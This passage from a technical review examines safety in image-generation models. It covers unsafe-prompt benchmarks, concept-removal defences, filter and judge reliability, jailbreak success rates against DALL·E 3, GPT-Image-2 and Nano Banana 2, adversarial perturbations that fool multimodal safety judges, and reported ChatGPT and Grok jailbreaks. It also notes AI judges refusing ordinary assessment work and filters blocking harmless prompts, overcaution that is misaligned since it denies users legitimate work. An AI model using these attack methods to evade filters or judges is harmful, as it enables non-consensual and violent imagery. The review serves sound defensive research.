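The second premise has better support, although rendered text still leaks into the scene in recent models. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 became better at attaching properties to the right objects when the paper's improved CLIP text encoder replaced the original, without further training of the generator. *Language-Image Alignment with Fixed Text Encoders* (2025) describes earlier work that replaced CLIP's text encoder with a language model and trained it together with the image encoder, which also improved the handling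 of relations and properties.

*Imag-Eval* (2026) tested whether image models could write deliberately misspelled words. The models usually did much worse than with correctly spelled words, and in 30% of the failures they wrote a different misspelling from the one requested. The test measures writing more than reading, but the results suggest that newer models still handle individual letters poorly.

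### Seven models and 1,184 unsafe prompts

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, tested whether better language understanding makes image models safer. They compared two diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise, with five multimodal language models that generate pictures. The diffusion models were Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster version, Turbo. The multimodal models were Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U.

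Leng and colleagues collected 1,184 prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures, many of them from posts on the message board 4chan. Each model generated ten pictures per prompt, 82,880 in total. They switched off all external safeguards, so the results reflect the models themselves. A prompt's unsafe score is the share of its ten pictures that an OpenAI moderation classifier labelled unsafe.

The gap was especially clear for "long template" prompts, which describe unsafe scenes in complex sentences. The diffusion models had mean scores of 0.280 and 0.200, while the multimodal models ranged from 0.300 for TokenFlow to 0.613 for Janus Pro. But this set has only 30 prompts, or 300 pictures per model, so the difference between TokenFlow and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is just six pictures.

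### Safe scores from damaged pictures

Leng and colleagues noticed that the diffusion models often produced pictures that were garbled or merely displayed the words of the prompt. They tested this with 50 of the 4chan prompts and a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced defective pictures 80.0% of the time for the unsafe prompts and 75.5% for the harmless ones. Turbo's rates were 66.0% and 66.5%, and no multimodal model exceeded 5.5%. Since harmless prompts failed about as often, a learned reaction to forbidden words can't explain the defects.

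The classifier labelled 99.4% of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe. If d is the share of damaged pictures and u is the share of intact pictures that are unsafe, then

$$\text{unsafe score}\approx(1-d)\,u$$

With d = 0.8, a model can't score much above 0.2 even if every intact picture is unsafe. Its score would then be low because it failed to draw the scene, which offers little protection against someone who rewords the request.

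Results in Chinese support the same point. When the researchers translated the long template prompts into Chinese, both diffusion models scored zero because their images were damaged or unrelated to the prompt, while Janus scored 0.183 and VILA-U scored 0.243.

Another possible explanation is that multimodal models make a prompt more harmful as they fill in details. Leng and colleagues asked three such models to rephrase the long template prompts and measured the toxicity of the rephrased versions. Toxicity fell from an average of 0.368 to between 0.117 and 0.247, which does not support this explanation.

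### How robust is the comparison?

The ranking of the models depends partly on the classifier. The main one agreed with human judgements on 89.2% of 400 pictures, and the second-best agreed on 73.5%. The table gives long-template scores from the second classifier, and from the main one after an added image filter had removed some pictures:

| Model | Main classifier, with filter | Second classifier, no filter |
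|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.190 | 0.383 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.150 | 0.337 |
| Bagel | 0.327 | 0.613 |
| Janus | 0.373 | 0.313 |
| Janus Pro | 0.443 | 0.657 |
| TokenFlow | 0.300 | 0.397 |
| VILA-U | 0.460 | 0.443 |

Under the second classifier, Janus scored lower than both diffusion models. It also scored lower than the 0.350 of FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion model that Leng and colleagues tested separately.

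It is also unclear how much of the gap the damaged pictures explain. Leng and colleagues measured damage on 4chan prompts, not on the long templates. Dividing each diffusion model's score by its share of intact pictures gives a rough correction for all the 4chan prompts. With the second classifier, this raises Turbo from 0.076 to about 0.22, above four of the five multimodal models, but raises Large only from 0.012 to 0.06, below all five. With the main classifier and the filter, Large rises to about 0.14 and Turbo to only 0.04. Damage clearly matters, but these results can't show whether it accounts for the whole gap. The correction may also be too large, because the researchers measured damage on 50 prompts they had chosen for their complexity.

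The study can't isolate the effect of the text encoder either, because the two groups also differ in their generators and training data. Newer systems such as FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image pair a multimodal encoder with a generator that removes noise, so they fit neither group.

### Clearer prompts and more capable models

If poor comprehension protects the diffusion models, clearer prompts should remove much of their advantage. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a test of this. GPT-4o rewrote the benchmark's 6,432 prompts, which span 14 categories, to make their meaning clear. Eight open models each generated two pictures per prompt, and a prompt counted as successful if an automatic judge found the intended risky content in either picture.

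The success rate ranged from 0.774 to 0.923. It generally rose with the models' ability to generate good images, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion model, had the highest rate, while the multimodal Janus-Pro reached 0.888. Leng and colleagues' results would suggest the reverse, although they tested Stable Diffusion 3.5. The benchmark may exaggerate the reversal, because Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX to check the prompts and dropped those that didn't work.

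Developers' choices also affect safety. PixArt-α had a rate of only 0.208 for explicit sexual content, compared with 0.976 for the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. Yet PixArt-α reached 0.928 for weapons and conflicts, so it generally followed prompts well. Zhang and colleagues infer that its developers had suppressed sexual content specifically. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily less safe in every category.

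Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, provide weaker evidence of a link between capability and risk. They report a correlation of 0.53 between GenEval scores and harmful pictures across only four models. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 47% of the time. The figure also appears to use only text-to-image requests. The correlation is −0.28 when calculated with the average rates for all image tasks, which the paper lists beside the GenEval scores.

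Show-o2, the newer version of Show-o, started from a different language model, Qwen2.5 instead of Phi-1.5. Its rate of harmful pictures from text prompts was 65.8%, compared with 60.6% for Show-o, and its rate of harmful text answers was 54.1%, compared with 15.5%. Other parts of the model may also have changed, so the new language model may not be the only cause.

### Harmless concepts that are harmful together

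Some pictures are harmful only because of how their contents combine. A syringe and a white powder are each harmless, but together they can suggest drug use. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 51 such pairs with 5,851 prompts written to bring out the harmful combination. They tested ten text-to-image models and three systems that also accept pictures.

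Their measures separate models that avoid the harm from models that fail to draw the scene. Let a be the share of prompts for which a model draws both concepts, and c the share of those pictures that are harmless. The overall share of prompts that don't produce the harmful combination is

$$(1-a)+a\,c$$

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, this is 0.514 + 0.486 × 0.147, or about 0.585. Most of its apparent safety comes from the first term, which represents cases where at least one concept is missing.

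| Model | Drew both concepts | Avoided the harm, all prompts | Avoided the harm when both concepts appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 58.5% | 14.7% |
| SDXL | 76.8% | 28.5% | 6.8% |
| Janus-Pro | 74.0% | 30.8% | 6.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.4% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 1.6% | 0.9% |

Models that drew both concepts more often also produced more harmful combinations. The multimodal Janus-Pro did about as well as SDXL, so the type of model seems to matter less than its ability to draw the requested scene. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew the requested scene 93.4% of the time, which suggests that the damage Leng and colleagues saw came from their unusual prompts or their setup rather than a general inability to interpret prompts.

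FLUX.1's result partly reflects how the test prompts were chosen. Zhang and colleagues generated pictures with FLUX.1 and kept only the prompts whose pictures matched the intended concepts. The trend among the other models doesn't depend on FLUX.1's score, though they were also tested on prompts chosen this way.

A multimodal encoder didn't solve the problem. In a separate test of 510 prompts, Qwen-Image, which uses one, drew both concepts 82.7% of the time, and only 7.5% of those pictures avoided the harm. Cross-modal alignment can't solve it either, because a picture of the harmful combination matches its prompt.

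Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that models represent the harm itself. FLUX.1's attention maps linked each concept to its place in the picture but showed no separate signal for the combination. CLIP also placed the combined pictures near pictures of the individual concepts. This evidence is limited because an attention map shows where words affect a picture and might not show whether the model represents harm. The combinations are also hard for safety filters to detect. When the researchers trained a filter on half the pairs, it detected 68% of harmful pictures from the other half, compared with 91% when training and testing used the same pairs.

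### The same encoder with a faster generator

Unsafe output can also change when the text encoder stays the same. Many developers speed up a model through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce in one to four steps what its "teacher" draws in dozens. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, gave 1,000 prompts for nudity to teachers and students, and also ran the teachers with fewer steps. An automatic detector found nudity in the following shares of pictures:

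| Model | Steps | Pictures with nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 28 | 24.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 16 | 24.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, student | 4 | 32.3% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 50 | 25.6% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 16 | 28.1% |
| Student trained from FLUX.1 dev | 4 | 32.8% |

Both students produced more nudity than their teachers. Changing only the number of steps had a smaller effect, and the rise of 0.6 percentage points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large could easily be due to chance.

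Faster models aren't always less safe. On prompts for violence, Turbo had a lower rate than its teacher (56.4% against 62.3%), while the FLUX student had a higher rate than its teacher. Turbo also scored lower than Large on the long template prompts in the study by Leng and colleagues.

Distillation makes it harder to remove an unwanted concept as well. A common removal method trains the generator to move away from the direction

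$$\delta=v(z,c)-v(z,\varnothing)$$

where v is the generator's prediction for a half-finished picture z, with a prompt c or with an empty one. This is the same kind of difference that Stable Diffusion exaggerates to make pictures follow their prompts. Ziv and Sharif found that Turbo's direction for nudity had a cosine of only 0.30 with its teacher's. Students learn to imitate pictures with the exaggeration already applied, which seems to distort δ. After removal, 8.2% of the teacher's pictures and 15.0% of Turbo's still contained nudity.

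Ziv and Sharif then designed a removal method for fast models. It reduced Turbo's rate from 32.3% to 3.2% by changing layers in the generator, while leaving the text encoder unchanged. Deliberate attacks still often succeeded, but the result shows that developers can make a model much safer on ordinary prompts without changing its language understanding.

### Understanding a request and refusing it

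A model can understand a harmful request and still carry it out. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) examines models that answer questions about several pictures and sorts their safe answers by why they were safe. For the older LLaVA-1.5, 47% of safe answers came from misunderstanding the request, and 2% were refusals that correctly explained the harm. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the figures were 6% and 10%. Most of its other safe answers were harmless but unhelpful replies to requests that it seemed to understand. These models produce text, not images, but the results show that a model can use better understanding to avoid harm.

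Lee and colleagues asked models that can also generate pictures whether their own outputs were unsafe, and compared the answers with an outside judge's. Many models' answers matched the judge's only about 60% of the time. That is weak evidence that the models can identify their own unsafe outputs, because a model with 60% unsafe outputs could get the same score by calling everything unsafe. But the researchers did find cases in which a model recognized a harmful request and still produced the picture.

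A stronger encoder doesn't automatically make harmful meanings easier to remove. *Keep It CALM* (2026) tested a method for removing unsafe meaning from text embeddings in CLIP, a larger open version of CLIP, and T5. In all three, the method changed the embeddings of unsafe prompts more than those of harmless prompts. The size of the changes varied, but the trade-off between removing unsafe meaning and preserving harmless meaning looked similar. These results describe embeddings, not generated images.

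Better language understanding should reduce the weaknesses that depend on misreading, such as look-alike letters, typing errors and swapped colours. But it also makes models better at carrying out harmful requests that are indirect, written in another language or dependent on a combination of concepts. Realistic fakes may also become a bigger problem. Leng and colleagues found that existing detectors generally had more trouble with pictures from the multimodal models, although retraining one detector on pictures from all seven models raised its accuracy above 90% for each model.

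A developer who installs a stronger text encoder can't rely on the old model's safety results. Some requests may have seemed safe only because the old model couldn't draw them.

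## How deployed image services are affected

Researchers usually test attacks on open models that they run themselves, so their results may not carry over to a hosted service such as ChatGPT.

### Hosted services and models run at home

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that services built on Google's Nano Banana 2 or OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 combine a prompt filter, safety training in the model and a filter on finished pictures. Users can't remove any of these protections, but an operator may let business customers loosen them. OpenAI offers developers a default moderation setting for GPT-Image models and a much more permissive one, so two apps built on the same model can block different pictures.

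Open models tend to have fewer safeguards. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, note that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had no safety measures built into the model. The download includes a separate safety checker, but users can switch it off. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the developers filtered the training data instead. Users cannot switch this filtering off, but it gives only limited protection. An automatic detector still found unsafe images for 60% of one set of sexual prompts.

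Most of the weaknesses found in the laboratory remain reachable on a hosted service, but some are harder to exploit there:

| Weakness | Hosted service | Open model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters and misleading suffixes | An attacker can send them, but can't search with the model's internals and must rely on transfer or trial and error | An attacker can search with full access |
| Words on a sign that change the scene | Reachable with an ordinary prompt | Reachable with an ordinary prompt |
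| Altered uploads | Reachable, especially if the service uses a public image encoder | Reachable |
| Tampered text encoder | Reachable only if the operator installs it | Reachable if the user downloads it |
| Poisoned training pictures | Reachable through the developer's data | Reachable through the developer's data |
| Plain request for a forbidden picture | Three layers stand in the way | Only the model's own training stands in the way once the user removes the filters |

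Attacks do not transfer reliably even between versions of Stable Diffusion, as Yang and colleagues showed with their suffixes. A hosted service's prompt rewriter could also remove a strange letter or suffix.

The last row of the table involves a different threat model from the others. When someone switches off the filter on their own computer, the harm falls on whoever appears in the pictures, and no one's system is attacked.

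### When the filter and the generator disagree

A text filter and an image generator often use different encoders, so the filter classifies a prompt from one representation and the generator makes the picture from another. An attack succeeds if the filter's encoder places the prompt among harmless ones and the generator's encoding leads to a forbidden picture.

If a service forbids pictures of birds, an attacker could use the suffix by Yang and colleagues that turned a car into a bird. A filter that interprets words much as people do would treat the prompt as a description of a car and allow it. A better language model might not improve the filter, because the prompt does seem to describe a car. The filter would need to account for how this particular generator misinterprets the prompt.

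The mismatch can also lead filters to block harmless prompts. An example prompt in *SafeGuider* describes bridesmaids' dresses in "nude tones". A crude word filter might reject this prompt even though the generator would draw ordinary dresses.

Qi and colleagues compared several text filters on two sets of prompts meant to produce sexual pictures. I2P contains prompts that people shared online, and P4D contains prompts that an automatic search optimized. The last column shows how many harmless MS-COCO captions each filter let through.

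| Filter | I2P prompts missed | P4D prompts missed | Harmless captions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.0% | 70.2% | 99.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 82.0% | 35.3% | 99.9% |
| AWS Comprehend | 85.0% | 63.0% | 98.8% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25.0% | 14.7% | 64.9% |
| GuardT2I | 25.5% | 11.0% | 52.3% |
| SafeGuider's classifier | 5.5% | 0.5% | 99.9% |

The three commercial filters missed most of the I2P prompts. OpenAI Moderation missed 99.2% of a separate set of prompts about violence, hate and other non-sexual themes. These are general-purpose text filters tested on their own, so the figures don't measure how often a complete service fails.

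Some of the misses may also have been correct decisions. Qi and colleagues counted every prompt in these sets as unsafe, but Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, found that I2P includes many safe prompts. After they removed those using GPT-4o, only 229 prompts remained.

GuardT2I translates the generator's embeddings back into ordinary language before classifying them. It missed far fewer attacks than the commercial filters but rejected nearly half of the harmless captions, so using the generator's embeddings is not enough to make a filter reliable.

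### SafeGuider: checking the generator's own embedding

SafeGuider runs each prompt through the generator's text encoder and takes the summary vector at the end-of-text marker. A three-layer network converts this vector into a safety score between 0 and 1, and any prompt that scores above 0.5 goes to the generator unchanged.

Qi and colleagues tested whether this vector can reveal unsafe prompts by measuring the distance between different kinds of prompt, using a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. Harmless captions were 0.993 away from prompts full of odd symbols and 0.496 away from prompts that used euphemisms. Prompts with euphemisms are harder to separate from harmless captions, and SafeGuider missed more of them.

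When a prompt's safety score is too low, SafeGuider searches for a version with fewer words that has a safety score of at least 0.8 and a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original. If dogs were forbidden, "a cat and a dog on a bench" might become "a cat on a bench", so the user would still get a picture.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the classifier missed at most 5.48% of the prompts in any test set. For FLUX.1, which also uses T5, the researchers trained a new classifier on T5's embeddings, and it missed at most 6.44%. Attackers who knew the whole design succeeded at most 1.84% of the time, because changes that got a prompt past the classifier usually also removed the prompt's forbidden meaning. Dropping words from prompts worked less well than detection, since the pictures from shortened prompts still contained 7% to 18% of the nudity that the detector had found in the originals.

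The defence has almost no effect on ordinary pictures, because most harmless prompts reach the generator unchanged. The average CLIPScore on MS-COCO captions was 28.41 both with and without it. The defence's main drawback is slower generation. Qi and colleagues report about 77 seconds per prompt, compared with 65 for Stable Diffusion alone, and most of the extra 12 seconds is spent searching for words to drop.

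The low miss rates may partly reflect the makeup of the training set. The harmless examples were captions of web photographs, while many of the harmful ones were prompts written for image generators, with requests for a particular artist's style or type of lighting. The classifier could have learned to tell captions from such prompts, as well as safe meanings from unsafe ones. It flagged 98.6% of I2P's non-sexual prompts, which is worrying if many of them were harmless. Testing it on harmless prompts from ordinary users of image generators would help settle this.

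SafeGuider also leaves a smaller mismatch in place, because it judges only the summary vector and not the full sequence that the generator receives.

### SafeText: moving unsafe prompts away

Hu and colleagues change the text encoder itself and need no separate filter. SafeText retrains the encoder on 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from the model-sharing site Civitai. With τ for the original encoder and $\tau_s$ for the new one, training lowers

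$$\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{p\in D_s}\|\tau_s(p)-\tau(p)\|+\frac{\lambda}{|D_u|}\sum_{p\in D_u}\left|\cos\big(\tau_s(p),\tau(p)\big)\right|$$

$D_s$ is the set of safe prompts and $D_u$ is the set of unsafe ones. The first term keeps the embeddings of safe prompts where they were, much as homoglyph unlearning does. The second term is smallest when the new embedding of an unsafe prompt is at a right angle to the old one. The weight λ is 0.2 in the main tests.

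If dogs were the forbidden subject, "a photo of a dog" would get a vector in an unrelated direction, while "a photo of a cat" would keep its original vector. The formula doesn't determine what the model draws instead of the dog.

A separate experiment by Hu and colleagues supports the focus on direction. They moved the embeddings of unsafe prompts by the same distance in two ways, either rotating them or lengthening them without changing their direction. Rotation removed 99.3% of the nudity that a detector had found in the original pictures, while lengthening removed only 35.7%.

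The comparison covered SafeText and six other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the table shows four of the seven. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, with zero for identical pictures. Here it compares pictures made from the same harmless prompt and starting noise before and after each method is applied. FID compares the full set of pictures from before with the full set from after.

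| Method | Part changed | Nudity removed, four sets of prompts | LPIPS, MS-COCO | FID, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Generator | 79.6% to 86.7% | 0.502 | 47.2 |
| SafeGen | Generator | 88.6% to 97.9% | 0.581 | 54.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 88.8% to 97.2% | 0.512 | 48.6 |
| SafeText | Text encoder | 98.7% to 99.4% | 0.218 | 28.4 |

Like SafeText, AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, yet it altered harmless images about as much as ESD did. Leaving the generator unchanged therefore can't fully explain SafeText's advantage. The two methods also train the encoder differently: AdvUnlearn uses the generator's noise predictions, whereas SafeText directly penalizes changes to the embeddings of safe prompts.

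SafeText removed at least 98.4% of the nudity when prompts came from three automatic attacks. Hu and colleagues also tested it on five other open models, including SDXL. Across these models, it removed at least 90.2% of the nudity, and LPIPS ranged from 0.129 to 0.344.

LPIPS and FID measure how much the pictures change here, and a changed picture isn't necessarily worse. SafeGen has one of the higher LPIPS values in the table, but Qi and colleagues found that it barely lowered CLIPScore on MS-COCO captions, from 28.41 to 28.33, so its pictures looked different but matched their prompts almost as well. SafeText clearly changes harmless pictures less than the other methods do, but these figures don't measure how much it lowers their quality.

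The averages could also hide worse results for harmless prompts, such as a request for a marble statue, that resemble forbidden ones. Chen and Zhu found a similar problem with backdoors. An automatic classifier had rated all of SafeText's safe training prompts as highly safe, so borderline prompts were unlikely to be protected.

Both defences are more useful to a hosted service than to the public, because a home user can leave out SafeGuider or replace SafeText's encoder with the original.

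### How often do safety judges get it right?

Every success rate in this field depends on a judge to decide which pictures count as violations. Kharlapenko and colleagues, of the AI security company White Circle, compared several automatic judges with human raters. Members of their team labelled about 1,300 pictures, mostly from commercial services. They counted only pictures that a rater called an explicit violation, not borderline cases.

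Precision here means the share of flagged pictures that people confirmed as violations, and recall means the share of confirmed violations that the judge flagged. The table gives precision first, then recall, for pictures that might contain nudity:

| Judge | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 67%, 8% | 71%, 24% | 17%, 5% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25%, 11% | 63%, 57% | 28%, 77% |
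| InternVL2 | 35%, 79% | 33%, 95% | 29%, 95% |
| Q16-CLIP | 27%, 57% | 80%, 19% | 22%, 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with detailed criteria | 67%, 70% | 68%, 71% | 56%, 91% |

The correct flags are the true rate times the recall, and also the reported rate times the precision. Therefore

$$\text{reported rate}=\text{true rate}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

People confirmed 22 of the 87 labelled pictures from Nano Banana 2, or 25%. On the same pictures, the rate would be 7% using NudeNet and 83% using InternVL2. Even using Gemini, the best of the five, it would be 41%.

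SafeText used NudeNet to measure its removal rates, and SafeGuider used it for many of its own. NudeNet's recall was much higher, at 55%, on pictures from Leonardo.ai, where violations were more common. It may therefore work reasonably well on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has no filters to remove the obvious cases, but it could still miss subtler nudity that remains after a defence is applied.

The human labels have limits too. The raters belonged to the research team and had little guidance. Their agreement was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and only 0.24 to 0.38 for hate, violence, self-injury and suicide, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers chose many of the nudity pictures because Gemini had scored them highly, which probably inflates Gemini's recall.

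Some newer models are hard to use as judges because they often refuse to assess the images. In a test with 582 images, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error on 261, and GPT-4.1 refused 242.

### Success rates on commercial services

Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested their own automated attack on nudity filters. They sent each prompt three times and counted it as successful if at least one picture broke the rule.

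| Service | Successful according to Gemini | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2, default setting | 5.1% | 3.3% |

If the three tries were independent, the confirmed rates would correspond to about 4.7%, 3.3% and 1.1% per picture. The oldest model, DALL·E 3, has the highest rate. OpenAI has released models newer than GPT-Image-2.

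The attack first required 2,500 requests to each service, and its success rates were lower. A hosted service could detect an account that sends thousands of suspicious prompts, but nobody monitors a model running on a home computer.

Other rules were sometimes easier to break than the rule against nudity. The success rate was an estimated 19.1% for graphic violence on GPT-Image-2 and 47.0% for self-injury on Nano Banana 2. People didn't check every picture, so the researchers took the success rate as judged by Gemini and multiplied it by Gemini's precision on a labelled sample. Raters also agreed less about these categories than about nudity.

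These rates are mostly well above the 1.1% to 1.4% in OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5. The models, rules and judges differ, and an attack that adapts to refusals is also likely to succeed more often than OpenAI's fixed set of prompts.

### What happens to older success rates

Several earlier papers report much higher success rates on DALL·E 3, such as 85.71% for the FGPI method and 31.33% for RPG-RT. Kharlapenko and colleagues reran or reimplemented several earlier methods and found confirmed success rates at or near zero on current services.

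Poor judges explain only part of the drop. Three of the methods, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, still succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on the open models they were designed for, but on DALL·E 3 they scored zero with both human raters and the judges from their own papers. The drop for these three came from the service's safeguards.

NudeNet was more clearly misleading as a judge of the RPG-RT attack. It counted successes for 17 of 33 prompts on DALL·E 3, or 52%. The stricter judge accepted only three of the 990 pictures, which Kharlapenko and colleagues give as 0.3%. Comparing these percentages exaggerates the fall, because the first is a share of prompts and the second is a share of pictures. The three pictures could come from as many as three prompts, which would be 9%.

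In another experiment, the researchers combined FLUX.2 klein with OpenAI's moderation system and changed only how strict the moderation was. Two attack methods succeeded on 8.3% and 13.0% of pictures at the lenient setting and on none at the strict one. Strict moderation can therefore stop attacks that the generator alone would not, but it would presumably also block more harmless pictures.

The new tests can't prove that the older figures were wrong when published. Companies have had time to block known attacks. FGPI's developers have not released their code, so the White Circle team rebuilt it from the description. White Circle also has a commercial interest in automated security testing. Still, published success rates measured on an open model or scored by an unchecked judge are a poor guide to what an attacker can do to a service today.

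### Small changes that mislead multimodal judges

Developers increasingly use multimodal language models to judge pictures, and an attacker who can alter a picture can mislead these models. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) changed each colour value in 750 unsafe pictures by at most 8/255, the same limit Chen and colleagues used for altered paintings. They then asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to rate the pictures' safety from 0 to 100 in five ways.

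The average score rose by 17 to 55 points, depending on the prompting method. With a short scoring prompt, it rose from 27.9 to 83.3. One method, which breaks a safety policy into smaller questions, gave the unsafe pictures an average of 81.8 even before any change, so that judge would have been unreliable without an attacker.

Wang and colleagues designed the changes using the judge's internals, so these are white-box results. Changes made for general-purpose models also transferred to two specialized safety judges built on them, raising their scores by 34 and 27 points. The evidence for closed models is much weaker. On GPT-5, the altered pictures gained less than one point, and that test measured picture quality, not safety. Wang and colleagues describe this as successful deception, but such a small gain would rarely change a decision.

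This weakness has little effect on the filter that checks a service's own output, because the user cannot alter the picture before the filter checks it. It matters more for pictures that people upload for editing or post on a social network. A company could also use this weakness to raise its model's rank on an automated leaderboard.

### ChatGPT and Grok in 2026

In June 2026, the British security company Mindgard told the BBC that it could get ChatGPT to produce sexualized and violent pictures with a prompt that didn't ask for them. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the BBC's report, identifies the version as GPT-5.4 and quotes Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, calling the prompt completely innocent.

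OpenAI said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt. Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised violent images* cites a BBC report that Mindgard first alerted OpenAI in May and received an automated reply, and that the company's first attempt at a fix was easy to get around. InternetUA adds that Mindgard also found ways around the later safeguards, while OpenAI continued to work on the problem.

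Mindgard had also reported that ChatGPT could produce fake nude pictures of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed this, but the researchers showed the BBC a new picture made another way, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. A month later, Axios reported in *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) that the ChatGPT weakness also affected SpaceXAI's chatbot, Grok.

These reports show that such pictures were possible, but they don't give a success rate or identify which part failed. The text encoder might have encoded the prompt incorrectly, but the chatbot's language model could equally have introduced the violent subject when it turned the request into a picture. A better match between text and image embeddings would not prevent the second failure.

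An image service can cause serious harm without any technical weakness. In early 2026, people complained that Grok was editing photographs of real people into sexualized pictures without their consent. If a service carries out a plain request like this, its model has processed both the words and the photograph correctly. The fault is in what the operator allows, and a more accurate encoder would only make the edit more convincing.

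### Who bears the harm

Users suffer when a picture doesn't match an honest request. Someone who copies a prompt with a hidden Greek letter, or uploads an altered painting, may waste time and money on wrong pictures or see something disturbing. Overcautious filters such as GuardT2I also harm users by rejecting harmless requests.

People shown in generated pictures are in a worse position than the service's users. They may never have used the service, and they can't protect themselves by choosing a safer one or checking a prompt. OpenAI's rules forbid intimate pictures made without consent, but this helps the person shown only if the safeguards stop the picture before someone shares it.

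Operators face damage to their reputations, possible legal claims and the expense of running several layers of filters. They can reduce the harm to others by closing accounts or changing a filter for all users at once. OpenAI combines automatic moderation with human review, so some of its staff or contractors presumably have to look at the worst material.

An open model has no operator who can stop a user from making harmful pictures of someone. Qi and colleagues cite a 2023 investigation by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which found more than 20,000 inappropriate AI-generated pictures on dark-web forums, including more than 3,000 that showed child abuse. A developer can release a safer version of an open model, but can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.
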